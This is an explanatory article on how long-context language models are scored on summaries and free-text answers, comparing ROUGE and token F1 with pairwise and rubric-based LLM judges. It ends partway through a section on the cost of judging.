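# Scoring Long-Context Language Models on Open-Ended Tasks: ROUGE and LLM Judges Compared

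## The problem of scoring free-form answers about long documents

A long-context language model can take tens of thousands of tokens or more as input, enough for a novel or the documents of a lawsuit. Researchers often test such a model by asking it for a summary or a free-text answer. No single wording is correct, so a program cannot check the output against an answer key. Instead, researchers commonly use two kinds of automatic score. An overlap score, such as ROUGE or token F1, counts the words or word sequences that the output shares with a reference answer, usually one that a person wrote in advance. An LLM judge is another large language model (LLM) that grades the output or picks the better of two outputs. Overlap scores and LLM judges can rank the same models differently, and anyone who wants to choose a model, or to show that a new one is better, then has to decide which ranking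 to trust.

### Closed and open-ended tasks

A token is the unit in which a language model processes text. It can be a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Long-Context Language Models Understand Long Contexts?*, counted the same documents in both words and tokens. The scientific papers averaged 16,988 words, or 20,887 tokens, and the film and television scripts averaged 28,483 words, or 36,412 tokens. At about 0.8 words per token, 100,000 tokens are roughly 80,000 words, the length of an ordinary novel. The ratio varies with the kind of text and the program that splits it into tokens, so published lengths are best read as approximate.

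On a closed task, a program can mark the output right or wrong. For a multiple-choice question, it compares the model's letter with the correct one. *SCROLLS* (2022), an early collection of long-document tests, defines exact match as a check in which the program converts the output and the reference to lowercase, removes punctuation and very common words, and tests whether the two strings are identical.

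An open-ended question can have many correct answers that are worded differently. For example, one question in the NarrativeQA test set is how Oscar is related to Dana in the script of *Ghostbusters II*. The reference answer is "her son", but "Dana is his mother" is just as correct and shares no words with it. NarrativeQA has two human answers to each question, and these also differ. In *SCROLLS*, their overlap is only about 58.7 on token F1, where 100 would mean the same words. Both people had the plot in front of them, so much of the difference presumably comes from wording rather than error.

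Longer outputs leave more room for variation. *ZeroSCROLLS* (Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues, 2023) lists human scores for two tests built largely on stories. People reach 93.5% on the multiple-choice test. The other test asks for a short summary in reply to a question, and one person's summary scores 23.6 out of 100 on ROUGE against three other people's summaries. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 22.6. Nobody can tell from the two ROUGE scores whether GPT-4 wrote nearly as well as people did or whether even a much better summary would score only slightly higher.

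One response is to drop free-text answers. *LongBench v2* (2024) uses only multiple-choice questions, on the grounds that ROUGE and F1 are unreliable and LLM judges are costly and possibly biased. This makes the marking trustworthy, but picking the right option doesn't show that a model can write a usable summary. The choice of format may also affect how models rank. *∞Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024; also written InfiniteBench) tests models on both kinds of question about the same collection of novels. Moonshot AI's Kimi-Chat beat GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions by 72.5 to 67.3, but GPT-4 led on the free-text questions by 22.2 to 16.5. The two sets contain different questions, so format is only one possible reason for the reversal. Even so, it would be rash to use multiple-choice scores as a substitute for free-text scores.

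### What the test sets contain

Five test sets are fairly representative of the tasks long-context models face. *Efficient Attentions for Long Document Summarization* (Huang, Cao et al., 2021) introduced GovReport, which pairs 19,466 reports from the US Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service with human-written summaries. The model must summarize each report.

QMSum uses transcripts of 232 meetings, including product-design sessions and committee meetings of the Welsh and Canadian parliaments. The model receives a transcript and a query, such as what the group said about production costs, and must summarise the relevant discussion. Zhong, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *QMSum*, told the people who wrote the reference summaries to use 50–150 words for general queries and 20–100 for specific ones. The length of a reference therefore depends partly on these instructions,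 and a model that has not been given them may write a good summary that falls outside the limits.

In NarrativeQA, the model is given a whole book or film script and a question about it, and the answer is usually a phrase. In InfiniteBench, the model has to summarize a novel. Because training data may include well-known novels and discussions of them, Zhang and colleagues replaced the names of main characters and other prominent entities in both the novels and the reference summaries. Multi-LexSum, from Shen, Lo and colleagues (2022), covers large US civil rights lawsuits. The model is given the court documents from one case, and the reference summaries come in up to three lengths, from a single sentence to several paragraphs.

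| Test set | Input | Average input, in words | Required output | Average reference, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | Government report | 9,400 | Summary | 553 |
| QMSum | Meeting transcript and query | 9,100 | Summary that answers the query | 70 |
| NarrativeQA | Book or film script and question | 51,700 | Short answer | 5 |
| InfiniteBench, novel summaries | Novel with changed names | about 83,000 | Plot summary | about 900 |
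| Multi-LexSum | Court documents of one lawsuit | 75,500 or more | Case summary in one of three sizes | 25, 130 or 650 |

The NarrativeQA figures are the word counts in *SCROLLS*. The InfiniteBench figures are the published 103,500 input tokens and 1,100 output tokens, converted at 0.8 words per token. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark that reuses these novels, gives a typical input of 154,000 tokens, about 50% more, so such figures should be treated as rough estimates.

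Some documents are also much longer than average. The longest NarrativeQA story runs to about 430,000 tokens, and Yen and colleagues found lengths of up to five million tokens in Multi-LexSum. Testers cut documents that exceed a model's input limit. Yen and colleagues remove text from the end, while *Moment-KV* (2026), a paper on memory-saving methods that uses the InfiniteBench novels, keeps the beginning and end and drops the middle. The reference summary still covers the whole book, so a model can lose points for chapters it never received, whichever kind of score the testers use.

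### Human grading and its cost

Researchers check automatic scores against human judgement because summaries and answers are for people to use, and a person who knows the document can see that two differently worded answers mean the same thing, or that a fluent one is wrong. *L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023) calls human judgement "the most accurate evaluation for open-ended tasks" and adds that LLMs cannot replace it.

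Few studies include much human grading because it takes so long. At 250 words a minute, one novel of 83,000 words takes about five and a half hours to read, and the 103 novels of InfiniteBench would take about 570 hours before any grading began. A grader who has read a book can assess every model's summary of it, but each new book must also be read. The best direct evidence on expert time comes from Multi-LexSum. Shen and colleagues report that an expert typically needs one to four hours to read a case and write its summary, and that even an experienced attorney may need ten or more for an unusually complex one. Grading a finished summary should be quicker than writing one, but a careful grader must still read the source.

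Document length also constrains dataset builders. For *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) had annotators write questions and answers from Wikipedia plot summaries, partly because working from the full stories was not tractable and partly to discourage questions that a single passage could answer. In *L-Eval*, a collection of more than 2,000 questions, three annotators scored the outputs of seven models from 1 to 5 on 85 open-ended questions about 12 documents. That is a respectable effort by the field's standards, but a small sample for ranking models.

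Human graders also disagree. Li and colleagues had one student write questions and answers about a long document and a second, who did not know the first, answer the questions and assess their quality. The second student found fault with 206 of 1,137 pairs, which leaves an agreement rate of 81.88%. The instructions required objective answers and ruled out open-ended ones, so agreement on the quality of a 900-word plot summary would probably be lower. A scoring method's agreement with human graders also depends on who the graders are. *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, a practitioner's guide, cites research in which experts in fields such as biology and economics preferred complete and faithful answers, while crowd workers often gave more weight to surface qualities such as concision.

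### How to measure agreement

An automatic score can agree with people at two levels. System-level agreement is how closely the ranking of models by their average score over all the questions matches the ranking by people's average grades. Item-level agreement is whether the score is higher for the answer a person preferred, or matches the grade a person gave to a single answer.

High agreement with people on individual comparisons does not guarantee high agreement on model rankings, or vice versa. Suppose people compare models A and B on 100 questions and prefer A's answer 52 times. A judge that matches 90 of those choices will still rank B first if all ten of its errors favour B, because A then wins only 42 comparisons. If people instead prefer A 80 times, a judge that gets 30% of the questions wrong, regardless of which model people preferred, still gives A 62 wins and ranks the models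 correctly. Errors that favour one model accumulate in an average, while scattered errors tend to cancel out, so bias in a score matters more for a ranking than the error rate suggests.

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead, and discordant if they do not. When there are no ties,

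τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs,

where n models form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Say that people rank three models A, B, C and an automatic score ranks them A, C, B. The pairs A–B and A–C are concordant and B–C is discordant, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and fully reversed ones give −1.

Tau is easier to interpret when converted to the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, which is (τ + 1)/2. A tau of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on 75% of pairs, and a tau of 0.8 means that they agree on 90%. Shaham and colleagues use this share to grade one of their tasks, in which a model must put shuffled chapter summaries back in order.

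With few models, tau moves in large steps. Three models allow only four values, and a random ordering has a one in six chance of matching the human ranking perfectly. People graded seven models in *L-Eval*, which gives 21 pairs, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to about 0.90. Tau also doesn't account for how much models differ in quality, so swapping two nearly equal neighbours lowers it as much as swapping two that are far apart.

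Researchers often report Cohen's kappa to show how well two raters agree, item by item, on categories such as "supported" and "not supported". Kappa is the raters' agreement beyond what chance would produce, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A value of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

### From overlap scores to LLM judges

Early long-document benchmarks scored free text by its overlap with reference texts. *SCROLLS* used ROUGE for summaries and F1 for free-text answers, though it acknowledged that ROUGE may undervalue a paraphrase with the same content. *ZeroSCROLLS* kept the same scores for models without task-specific training. In *LongBench* (2023), Bai, Lv and colleagues chose ROUGE-L and F1, citing the high cost of human annotation and calls to commercial models. That same year, An and colleagues compared such scores with human grades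 on long documents and found that they agreed poorly unless the models were told how long an answer to write. InfiniteBench still scored its novel summaries with a form of ROUGE in early 2024. Later that year, Yen and colleagues replaced overlap scores with grading by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for NarrativeQA and both of their summary tasks, but kept ROUGE for InfiniteBench's free-text questions, where most answers are names. LLM judges have since become common, and *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems* recommends calibrating them against human annotations before use. *Flora* (2025) still describes the first LongBench as widely used and reports results on it alongside *LongBench v2*, whose multiple-choice questions also appear in *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026). Readers comparing long-context models across papers will therefore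 find overlap scores, judges' verdicts and multiple-choice accuracy, sometimes for the same model.

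## How ROUGE and token F1 compute a score

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) defined the ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) measures and tested them on summaries of news articles. ROUGE is still the most common score in the field. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found it in 79% of the summarisation papers it surveyed from recent conferences.

### Counting shared words: ROUGE-N

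The program first splits both texts into tokens. For ROUGE, these are normally whole lowercase words without punctuation, unlike the word pieces that a language model processes. The program can then stem the words, cutting off endings so that "approved" and "approving" count as the same word. Next, it lists the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, in each text. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs.

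The program then counts matches, and it clips the count: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "the" twice, an output that consists of "the" ten times gets two matches. The formulas are:

matches = sum, over all distinct n-grams, of the smaller of the two counts (output and reference)

precision = matches / number of n-grams in the output

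recall = matches / number of n-grams in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals twice the number of matching n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams in both texts.

Lin's original ROUGE-N measured only recall. That was enough for the evaluation campaign in which Lin used it, because the rules capped summary length. *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* (Lin, 2005), the notes to a later version of the software, added precision and F1 for cases with no enforced length. Long-document tests often set no strict limit, so they usually use F1.

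If the reference is "the council approved the bridge in march" (seven words) and the output is "councillors voted in march to build the crossing" (eight words), there are three matches: "in", "march" and "the". "The" counts only once because the output has it once, though the reference has it twice. Precision is 3/8, recall is 3/7, and the ROUGE-1 F1 is 6/15, or 0.40. For ROUGE-2, the reference has six word pairs and the output has seven. Only "in march" appears in both, so F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. Many papers multiply these scores by 100, which would give 40 and 15 here.

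### Word order: ROUGE-L and its sentence-split variant

ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A program finds its length by filling in a table. Let L(i, j) be the length of the LCS of the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the output, with L = 0 when either is empty. Then

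L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if reference word i and output word j are the same,

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1) if they differ.

The last cell of the table holds the length of the LCS of the full texts. Dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall, dividing it by the length of the output gives precision, and F1 follows as before. In the bridge example, the LCS is "in march", which has two words, so F1 is 4/15, or 0.27. The output also contains "the", but it can't be added to this sequence because it comes after "march" in the output, while both occurrences in the reference come before "in".

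Lin illustrates the difference between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L with the reference "police killed the gunman". The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with the reference, so they tie on ROUGE-2, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.50, respectively. But ROUGE-L can miss matching words. It also gives "the gunman police killed" 0.50, because the longest common subsequence can include "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both.

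This matters more in a summary of many sentences, where two writers may put the same facts in a different order. Lin therefore defined a summary-level variant. For each reference sentence, the program finds the LCS with each output sentence and marks every reference word that appears in at least one LCS. Suppose a reference sentence is A B C D E and the output has two sentences, A B F G H and A C H I E. The LCS is A B with the first and A C E with the second. Together they cover A, B, C and E, which gives four matches out of five. The program adds up the matches for all reference sentences, then divides that sum by the number of words in the reference to get recall and by the number in the output to get precision.

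The two variants can give very different scores. Suppose the reference is "the council approved the bridge" followed by "work starts in may", and the output has the same two sentences in reverse order. On the whole text, the LCS is the longer sentence, five words out of nine, so ROUGE-L is 0.56. The sentence-split variant matches all nine words and gives 1. Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022), a widely used Python package, calls the variants rougeL and rougeLsum. For rougeLsum, it splits sentences at line breaks. If a summary is one unbroken paragraph and the package's option to split it is off, the whole text counts as a single sentence and rougeLsum loses its advantage.

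### Token F1

Token F1 uses the same formula as the F1 version of ROUGE-1 but prepares the text differently. It became common through SQuAD, a test set in which a program answers questions about a short passage. The standard scoring script converts both answers to lowercase and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". It then counts clipped matches between the remaining words, regardless of order:

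token F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the reference)

In an example from a Stanford University course handout, a system answers "Einstein" when the reference is "Albert Einstein". Precision is 100%, recall is 50% and F1 is 66.67%. Exact match would give zero. In the bridge example, removing the articles leaves five words in the reference and seven in the output. They share "in" and "march", so token F1 is 4/12, or 0.33. ROUGE-1 is 0.40 only because it counts the articles.

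Token F1 suits answers of a few words, where one missing or extra word matters. On a paragraph it behaves much like ROUGE-1.

### What the number leaves out

The bridge output means nearly the same thing as the reference but scores at most 0.40. "Voted to build" gets no credit as a match for "approved", nor does "crossing" for "bridge". Function words count as much as names or dates, and two of the output's three matches are "in" and "the", which carry no information about the decision.

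Both metrics compare the output only with the reference, not with the source document. If an output adds a true and important detail that the reference omits, the extra words lower its precision just as an invented detail would. If the reference contains a mistake, an output that repeats it scores higher than one that corrects it. A 900-word summary of a novel must leave out most of the plot, so its score depends heavily on whether the model and the reference writer happened to choose the same events.

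Stemming helps little with paraphrase. The Porter stemmer, the usual choice, reduces "councillors" to "councillor", which still does not match "council". Removing stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of", eliminates uninformative matches but adds no credit for synonyms. In the bridge example, it leaves four words in the reference and five in the output, with only "march" in common, so ROUGE-1 falls to 0.22.

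### Several references

More references give an output more wordings to match. Suppose a second person summarises the same decision as "in march councillors voted for a new crossing". The output shares five words with this reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 10/16, or 0.63. The final score is 0.63 if the program takes the higher score and 0.51 if it averages the two.

Lin's 2004 definition takes the best match. In the 2005 software notes, Lin recommends the average for summaries, because several different summaries can be equally good. For translations and definition questions, where matching one acceptable answer is enough, Lin recommends the best match. The Stanford handout likewise takes the maximum over three human answers for SQuAD.

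The 2004 software also used jackknifing. With M references, it leaves out each one in turn, takes the highest score against the remaining M − 1, and averages the M results. This is meant to make human and machine scores comparable, since a human summary can be scored only against the other people's summaries. With two references, jackknifing gives the same result as averaging, so the bridge output would again get 0.51.

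Rankings can also depend on which reference the dataset contains. Casola and colleagues tested this on three collections of short summaries that have several human references per document. They ranked the systems 100 times, each time using randomly drawn references, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. With one reference per document, ROUGE rankings often agreed only weakly or moderately, and some pairs of rankings had a negative tau. They also tested BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words in context. In a collection of 100 news articles, best-match ROUGE with five to ten references was about as stable as BERTScore with one. Averaging scores over references gave more stable rankings than taking the best match. Rankings were much more stable in a third collection, where the references had at most 75 characters.

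These documents were not long, and two of the three collections had only four systems to rank. But a test that uses about 100 novels, with one summary of each, has no obvious protection against the same problem.

### Why scores for long summaries fall in a narrow band

Any two English texts of a few hundred words share many function words, so even an irrelevant summary gets some minimum ROUGE-1 score. Longer texts come closer to the usual mix of common words, so this minimum varies little from one long summary to the next.

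Scores also have a practical ceiling well below 100, because a perfect score would require copying the reference and people who write independently rarely choose the same phrases. When Casola and colleagues scored each human summary against the others for the same document, the average ROUGE-L was 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100 in the three collections. Shaham and colleagues report a similarly low 23.6 for people who summarised stories, though on a different form of ROUGE.

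Yang and Wan (2022), in *Investigating Metric Diversity for Evaluating Long Document Summarisation*, measured both ends of the score range. They used long summaries of scientific papers, cut off at 600 words, and averaged the scores over ten random samples of 22 papers. Alongside five summarisation systems, they scored some texts that were clearly not good summaries. They also built an artificial near-best summary by selecting the sentence in the paper most similar to each sentence of the reference.

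| Text scored | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random sentences from the paper | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| First ten sentences of the paper | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Five summarisation systems | 0.34–0.42 | 0.07–0.13 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Only the stopwords of the reference | 0.50 | 0.15 | not reported |
| Most similar source sentence for each reference sentence | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

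The stopword text contains no information about the paper, but it beats all five systems on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. No system could produce it without seeing the reference, but it shows how much of the score can come from common words. Every word in it matches, so its precision is 1, and an F1 of 0.50 then implies a recall of about one third. This means roughly a third of the words in these references were stopwords.

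Four of the five systems scored within 0.03 of each other on ROUGE-1, and each system's score had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across the ten samples. The averages alone therefore give little basis for ranking those four, though comparing them paper by paper could still reveal a consistent difference. The systems are older than today's large language models, but that doesn't affect the floor or the arithmetic.

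### Trivial answers that score like real systems

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested how well an answer can score on ROUGE-L without answering the question. They used ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They tried two trivial methods, one that repeated the question five times and one that returned the answer to a random question from the training data. They compared these with two published systems, RAG and BART + DPR, which retrieve Wikipedia passages before writing an answer, and with a stronger retrieval system of their own.

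Each question has about 12 human answers on average, and each score is the best match among them. The test's organisers kept its human answers hidden, so the rows for human answers have only validation scores.

| Answer scored | F1, validation | ROUGE-L, validation | F1, test | ROUGE-L, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random training answer | 17.8 | 16.2 | 17.1 | 15.5 |
| Question repeated five times | 16.6 | 20.0 | 14.8 | 16.9 |
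| RAG | 17.2 | 16.1 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.8 | 18.5 | 17.9 | 17.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 25.6 | 24.4 | 22.9 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer | 26.7 | 21.2 | – | – |
| Best-matching pair of human answers | 29.5 | 26.2 | – | – |

On ROUGE-L, both trivial methods beat RAG on both sets of questions. Repeating the question also beat BART + DPR on the validation set and came within 0.5 points of it on the test set. The best-matching pair of human answers scored only 6.2 points higher than repeating the question.

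A question usually contains names and topic words that a good answer would mention, so copying it produces some matches. Repeating it makes the output longer, and Krishna and colleagues found that longer outputs get higher ROUGE-L scores on this test. Repetition probably also helps with word order, since each copy gives another chance to extend the common subsequence. A random answer has the right style and the usual function words, and with a dozen references it needs to resemble only one.

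The highest scores are also hard to interpret. Krishna and colleagues' system scored 24.4 on ROUGE-L and the longest human answer scored 21.2, but people who compared the two preferred the human answer by 68% to 14%. The trivial methods scored well below this system, but ROUGE-L could not separate them from the two published systems.

The table also gives the repeated question a higher ROUGE-L (20.0) than F1 (16.6). Lin points out that ROUGE-L can never exceed the F1 for single words on the same pair of texts, because the LCS is only a part of the words they share. The two calculations must therefore have differed in how they prepared the text or weighted precision and recall. The removal of articles for token F1 is one likely reason. Comparing a ROUGE figure with an F1 figure can thus be misleading even within a single table.

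### Software and settings

"ROUGE" refers to a family of formulas and several programs. By default, Lin's original Perl package keeps stopwords, doesn't stem, weights precision and recall equally, and averages over references. Google designed its Python package to reproduce the Perl results and warns that some other Python versions give different ones. Programmers also use Google's code through other tools, such as Hugging Face's ROUGE function. According to code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, Google's package was downloaded about a million times in a month, roughly four years after its latest release.

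A program meant to imitate another can still have different defaults. For several references, the documentation for Lightning AI's Python version, *ROUGE Score*, lists the best match as the default, whereas Lin's package uses the average. Implementations also differ on stopword removal. The original Perl list has about 600 words, and Google left the option out partly because the list includes the names of days and months. With that list, "march" would presumably be removed from the bridge example, and the score would drop to zero.

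| Setting | ROUGE-1 of the bridge output |
|---|---|
| F1, all words kept | 0.40 |
| Recall only | 0.43 |
| Porter stemming | 0.40 |
| Function words removed | 0.22 |
| Function words and month names removed | 0 |
| Second reference added, average | 0.51 |
| Second reference added, best match | 0.63 |

A one-sentence example exaggerates the effect, and a setting that shifts every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Comparing a new model's score with one copied from an earlier paper that used different settings is risky. When systems score as closely as those in Yang and Wan's test, a small shift can reverse their order.

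A ROUGE score also depends on which package and version computed it. According to the 2005 notes, earlier 1.5 releases of the original package ignored the last item in the evaluation list when computing averages. Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023), a review of more than two thousand publications that use ROUGE, found that most omit details needed to reproduce their scores. Many also relied on nonstandard packages with defects that produce incorrect scores.

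A paper that reports ROUGE should name the package and version, and state whether the score is recall or F1. It should also state whether the program stemmed words or removed stopwords, and which stopword list it used. For ROUGE-L, readers need to know whether the program compared whole texts or separate sentences, and how it found the sentence boundaries. They also need to know the number of references, how the program combined them, and any length at which it truncated the outputs. For token F1, the paper should explain how the program normalized the text and how it scored questions with several reference answers. Publishing the outputs too is better still, because anyone can then rescore all the models with the same program.

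## How an LLM judge produces a win rate or a grade

A program inserts the question, one or two outputs and any supporting text into a fixed prompt, sends the prompt to the LLM judge, and reads a verdict from the reply. It then averages the verdicts over all questions to get one number per model. In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two outputs or calls a tie, and the average is a win rate. In reference-based grading, the judge grades a single output against the reference answer.

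### Pairwise judging against a fixed baseline

An and colleagues compare every model with the same baseline, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, an OpenAI model from June 2023 that accepts about 16,000 tokens. For each question, the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the two outputs. It doesn't receive the document, because GPT-4, the stronger of their two judges, could not take such long inputs. The judge therefore relies on the reference answer, rather than its own reading of the document, to judge whether each output is correct.

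LLM judges tend to rate longer, more detailed answers higher, and a judge without the document often can't check whether a detail is true. An and colleagues added a line to the prompt saying that information missing from the reference answer "cannot be considered as advantages". If the judge follows this instruction, adding a true fact that isn't in the reference neither helps nor hurts an output, whereas under ROUGE or token F1 it would lower precision.

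A judge may also favour an output for its position in the prompt, so An and colleagues have it compare each pair twice, in opposite orders. A judge that always chose the first output would give each model one win and one loss per question, for a win rate of 50%. Swapping the order keeps position from helping either model, but questions that the judge decides on position alone still don't measure quality.

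GPT-4 judged 96 questions about 17 documents, which gives 192 verdicts per model. Anthropic's Claude 1.3-100k won 96 of them, tied 42 and lost 54. With a tie counted as half a win,

win rate = (wins + ties / 2) / verdicts = (96 + 21) / 192 = 60.94%.

An and colleagues don't state this formula, but it reproduces 18 of the 21 win rates they report for GPT-4 as judge. The other three fit if a few verdicts are missing. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo-4k has 38 wins and 69 ties, which would give a win rate of 37.76% over 192 verdicts. The published figure is 39.83%, which matches 182 verdicts. The program probably found no usable verdict in ten of the judge's replies and dropped them. A paper that reports a win rate should also report how many verdicts it was calculated from.

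| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate | Wins as a share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1.3-100k | 96 | 42 | 54 | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4-32k | 76 | 56 | 60 | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k (baseline) | 0 | 192 | 0 | 50.0% | 0% |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 51 | 61 | 80 | 42.4% | 26.6% |
| Vicuna1.5-13b-16k | 36 | 59 | 97 | 34.1% | 18.8% |

The last column shows why the treatment of ties matters. GPT-4-32k won more often than it lost, but a reader who took 39.6% as its win rate would think it worse than the baseline. Judges also differ in how often they call ties. GPT-4 called a tie in 29% of its verdicts on GPT-4-32k, while GPT-3.5, the second judge, called one in 14%, though on a larger set of 181 questions.

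The 192 verdicts come from only 96 questions, and the two verdicts on a question will often agree. If they always did, the standard error of GPT-4-32k's win rate would be about four points, so its 54.2% could easily be due to chance. Questions about the same document are probably related too, which would increase the uncertainty.

### Grading an answer from 0 to 3

Yen and colleagues use reference-based grading, with GPT-4o as the judge. For a NarrativeQA question, the judge receives the question, the reference answers and one output, again without the document. The prompt tells it to reason step by step and then give two scores. Fluency is 0 if the answer is incoherent, repetitive or incomplete, and 1 otherwise. Correctness has four levels:

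| Correctness | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | The output does not agree with any reference answer |
| 1 | It agrees in part, for example on the date but not on the person |
| 2 | It fully agrees with a reference answer but adds completely irrelevant information |
| 3 | It fully agrees and contains only relevant information |

The program multiplies the two scores and rescales the result:

grade = 100 × fluency × correctness / 3

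An answer can therefore get 0, 33, 67 or 100. Wording shouldn't affect the grade, so a judge that follows the rubric should give a 3 to "Dana is his mother", the *Ghostbusters II* answer that has no words in common with its reference.

Models that behave very differently can have the same average. A model that gets every answer partly right averages 33, and so does one that answers a third of the questions perfectly and the rest wrongly. Publishing the number of answers at each level helps someone who needs dependable answers tell the two apart.

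### Grading a summary claim by claim

A summary contains too many facts for a single score from 0 to 3. Yen and colleagues instead apply recall and precision to facts, in four steps:

1. GPT-4o splits the reference summary into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one fact. The program saves the list and reuses it for every model.
2. For recall, the judge receives the claims and the output, and counts the claims that the output supports.
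3. For precision, the judge receives the reference summary and the output. It counts the output's sentences and how many of them the reference supports.
4. In a separate prompt, the judge reads only the output and gives it a fluency score of 0 or 1.

The final score is the F1 of precision and recall, multiplied by fluency. For example, if an output supports 12 of 20 claims, recall is 0.6. If the reference supports 7 of the output's 10 sentences, precision is 0.7. Then

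F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 + 0.7) = 0.84 / 1.3 = 0.65.

A summary keeps its F1 score if the judge rates it fluent and gets 0 if the judge rates it incoherent. This prevents a model from earning points by repeating one sentence hundreds of times, but it also means that a wrong fluency verdict erases a summary's entire score. If a model's summaries all have an F1 of 0.65 and the judge wrongly rejects 5 out of 100, the average falls from 0.65 to about 0.62.

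The judge's prompts include a worked example about a 2020 lawsuit over curfews in Los Angeles and San Bernardino. The output supports four of the seven claims, and the reference supports three of the output's four sentences, so F1 is again 0.65. The remaining sentence describes the plaintiffs' arguments that the curfews were not narrowly tailored and came without sufficient notice. It counts as unsupported because the expert's summary mentions neither argument. Both may well appear in the court documents, but the judge isn't given those. A true detail that the reference omits can therefore lower this score, as it can lower ROUGE.

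Recall counts claims while precision counts sentences, so the way a model divides its text can affect the result. If the model had put the three unsupported statements in the summary with seven supported sentences into one sentence, precision would be 7/8 instead of 7/10 and F1 would rise from 0.65 to 0.71, with no change in content. The precision prompt also accepts a sentence whose major facts match the reference even if its dates or names don't appear there, so an invented date can go unnoticed.

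For Multi-LexSum, the judge checks recall against claims from the short reference summary and precision against the long one. An output can reach full recall by covering the main points, and it can add many secondary points without losing precision. Each novel has only one reference summary, used for both checks, so a model that chooses different events than the reference writer did loses points, as it does under ROUGE.

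This method depends on an accurate and complete list of claims. Yen and colleagues checked 105 claims from 25 Multi-LexSum summaries by hand and found no factual errors, though GPT-4o had missed a possible key point in one summary. The later steps are more open to dispute. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones, most disagreements were over claims that the output only partly supported. For example, if a summary left out the name of a government department, GPT-4o tended to accept the claim, while people tended to reject it.

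### Is the win rate reference-free?

Yen and colleagues do not use win rates like those in *L-Eval*. They object that these "reference-free" scores "neglect the available answer annotations" and always require a pair of models.

The first objection doesn't fit An and colleagues' account. They give the judge the reference answer, write that the results "mainly depend on the reference answer and user questions", and count LLM judges among their reference-based metrics. The line about extra details would also make no sense without a reference. An and colleagues' judge uses the reference to choose between two outputs, whereas Yen and colleagues' judge measures one output against it.

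The second objection is correct. A win rate describes a model only in relation to the baseline, and this has several consequences.

### What the baseline does to a ranking

The baseline's input limit can affect the result. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k accepts about 16,000 tokens, and An and colleagues cut the end off longer documents. Their NarrativeQA documents average about 62,000 tokens. A model with a larger limit may therefore win a comparison only because the baseline never received the relevant passage. The larger limit is a real advantage over this baseline, but it may not be one over another model that can accept the whole book.

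A baseline also goes out of date. Current models would presumably beat a model from 2023 on nearly every question, and win rates of 97% and 98% are too close to show much about which of two models is better. Switching to a newer baseline separates the models' win rates again, but the new rates can't be compared with the old ones. An and colleagues released all the outputs they generated, so later researchers can at least reuse the same baseline answers.

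Even a perfectly consistent judge can produce rankings that depend on the baseline. Consider three models, three questions and the following preferences:

| Question | Best output | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three questions, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. These preferences form a cycle, even though the judge is consistent on each question. C ranks first if A is the baseline, because C's win rate is 67% and B's is 33%. A ranks first if B is the baseline, and B ranks first if C is the baseline.

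An and colleagues' design can't reveal such a cycle, because it never compares the other models directly with each other. Comparing every pair can reveal one, but researchers must then decide how to rank the models in it. Average grades always produce a consistent order, though models can tie. If the best, second and worst outputs in this example get grades of 3, 2 and 1, all three models average 2.

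### Cost and sensitivity

Judging models in pairs is manageable if every model is compared with the same baseline. The table shows the number of judge calls for 100 questions or summaries and ten models. In the first row, one of the ten models is the baseline.

| Design | Calls for 10 models | Further calls to add an 11th |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, one baseline, both orders | 1,800 | 200 |
| Pairwise, every pair, both orders | 9,000 | 2,000 |
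| Yen and colleagues, answers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Yen and colleagues, summaries | 3,100 | 300 |

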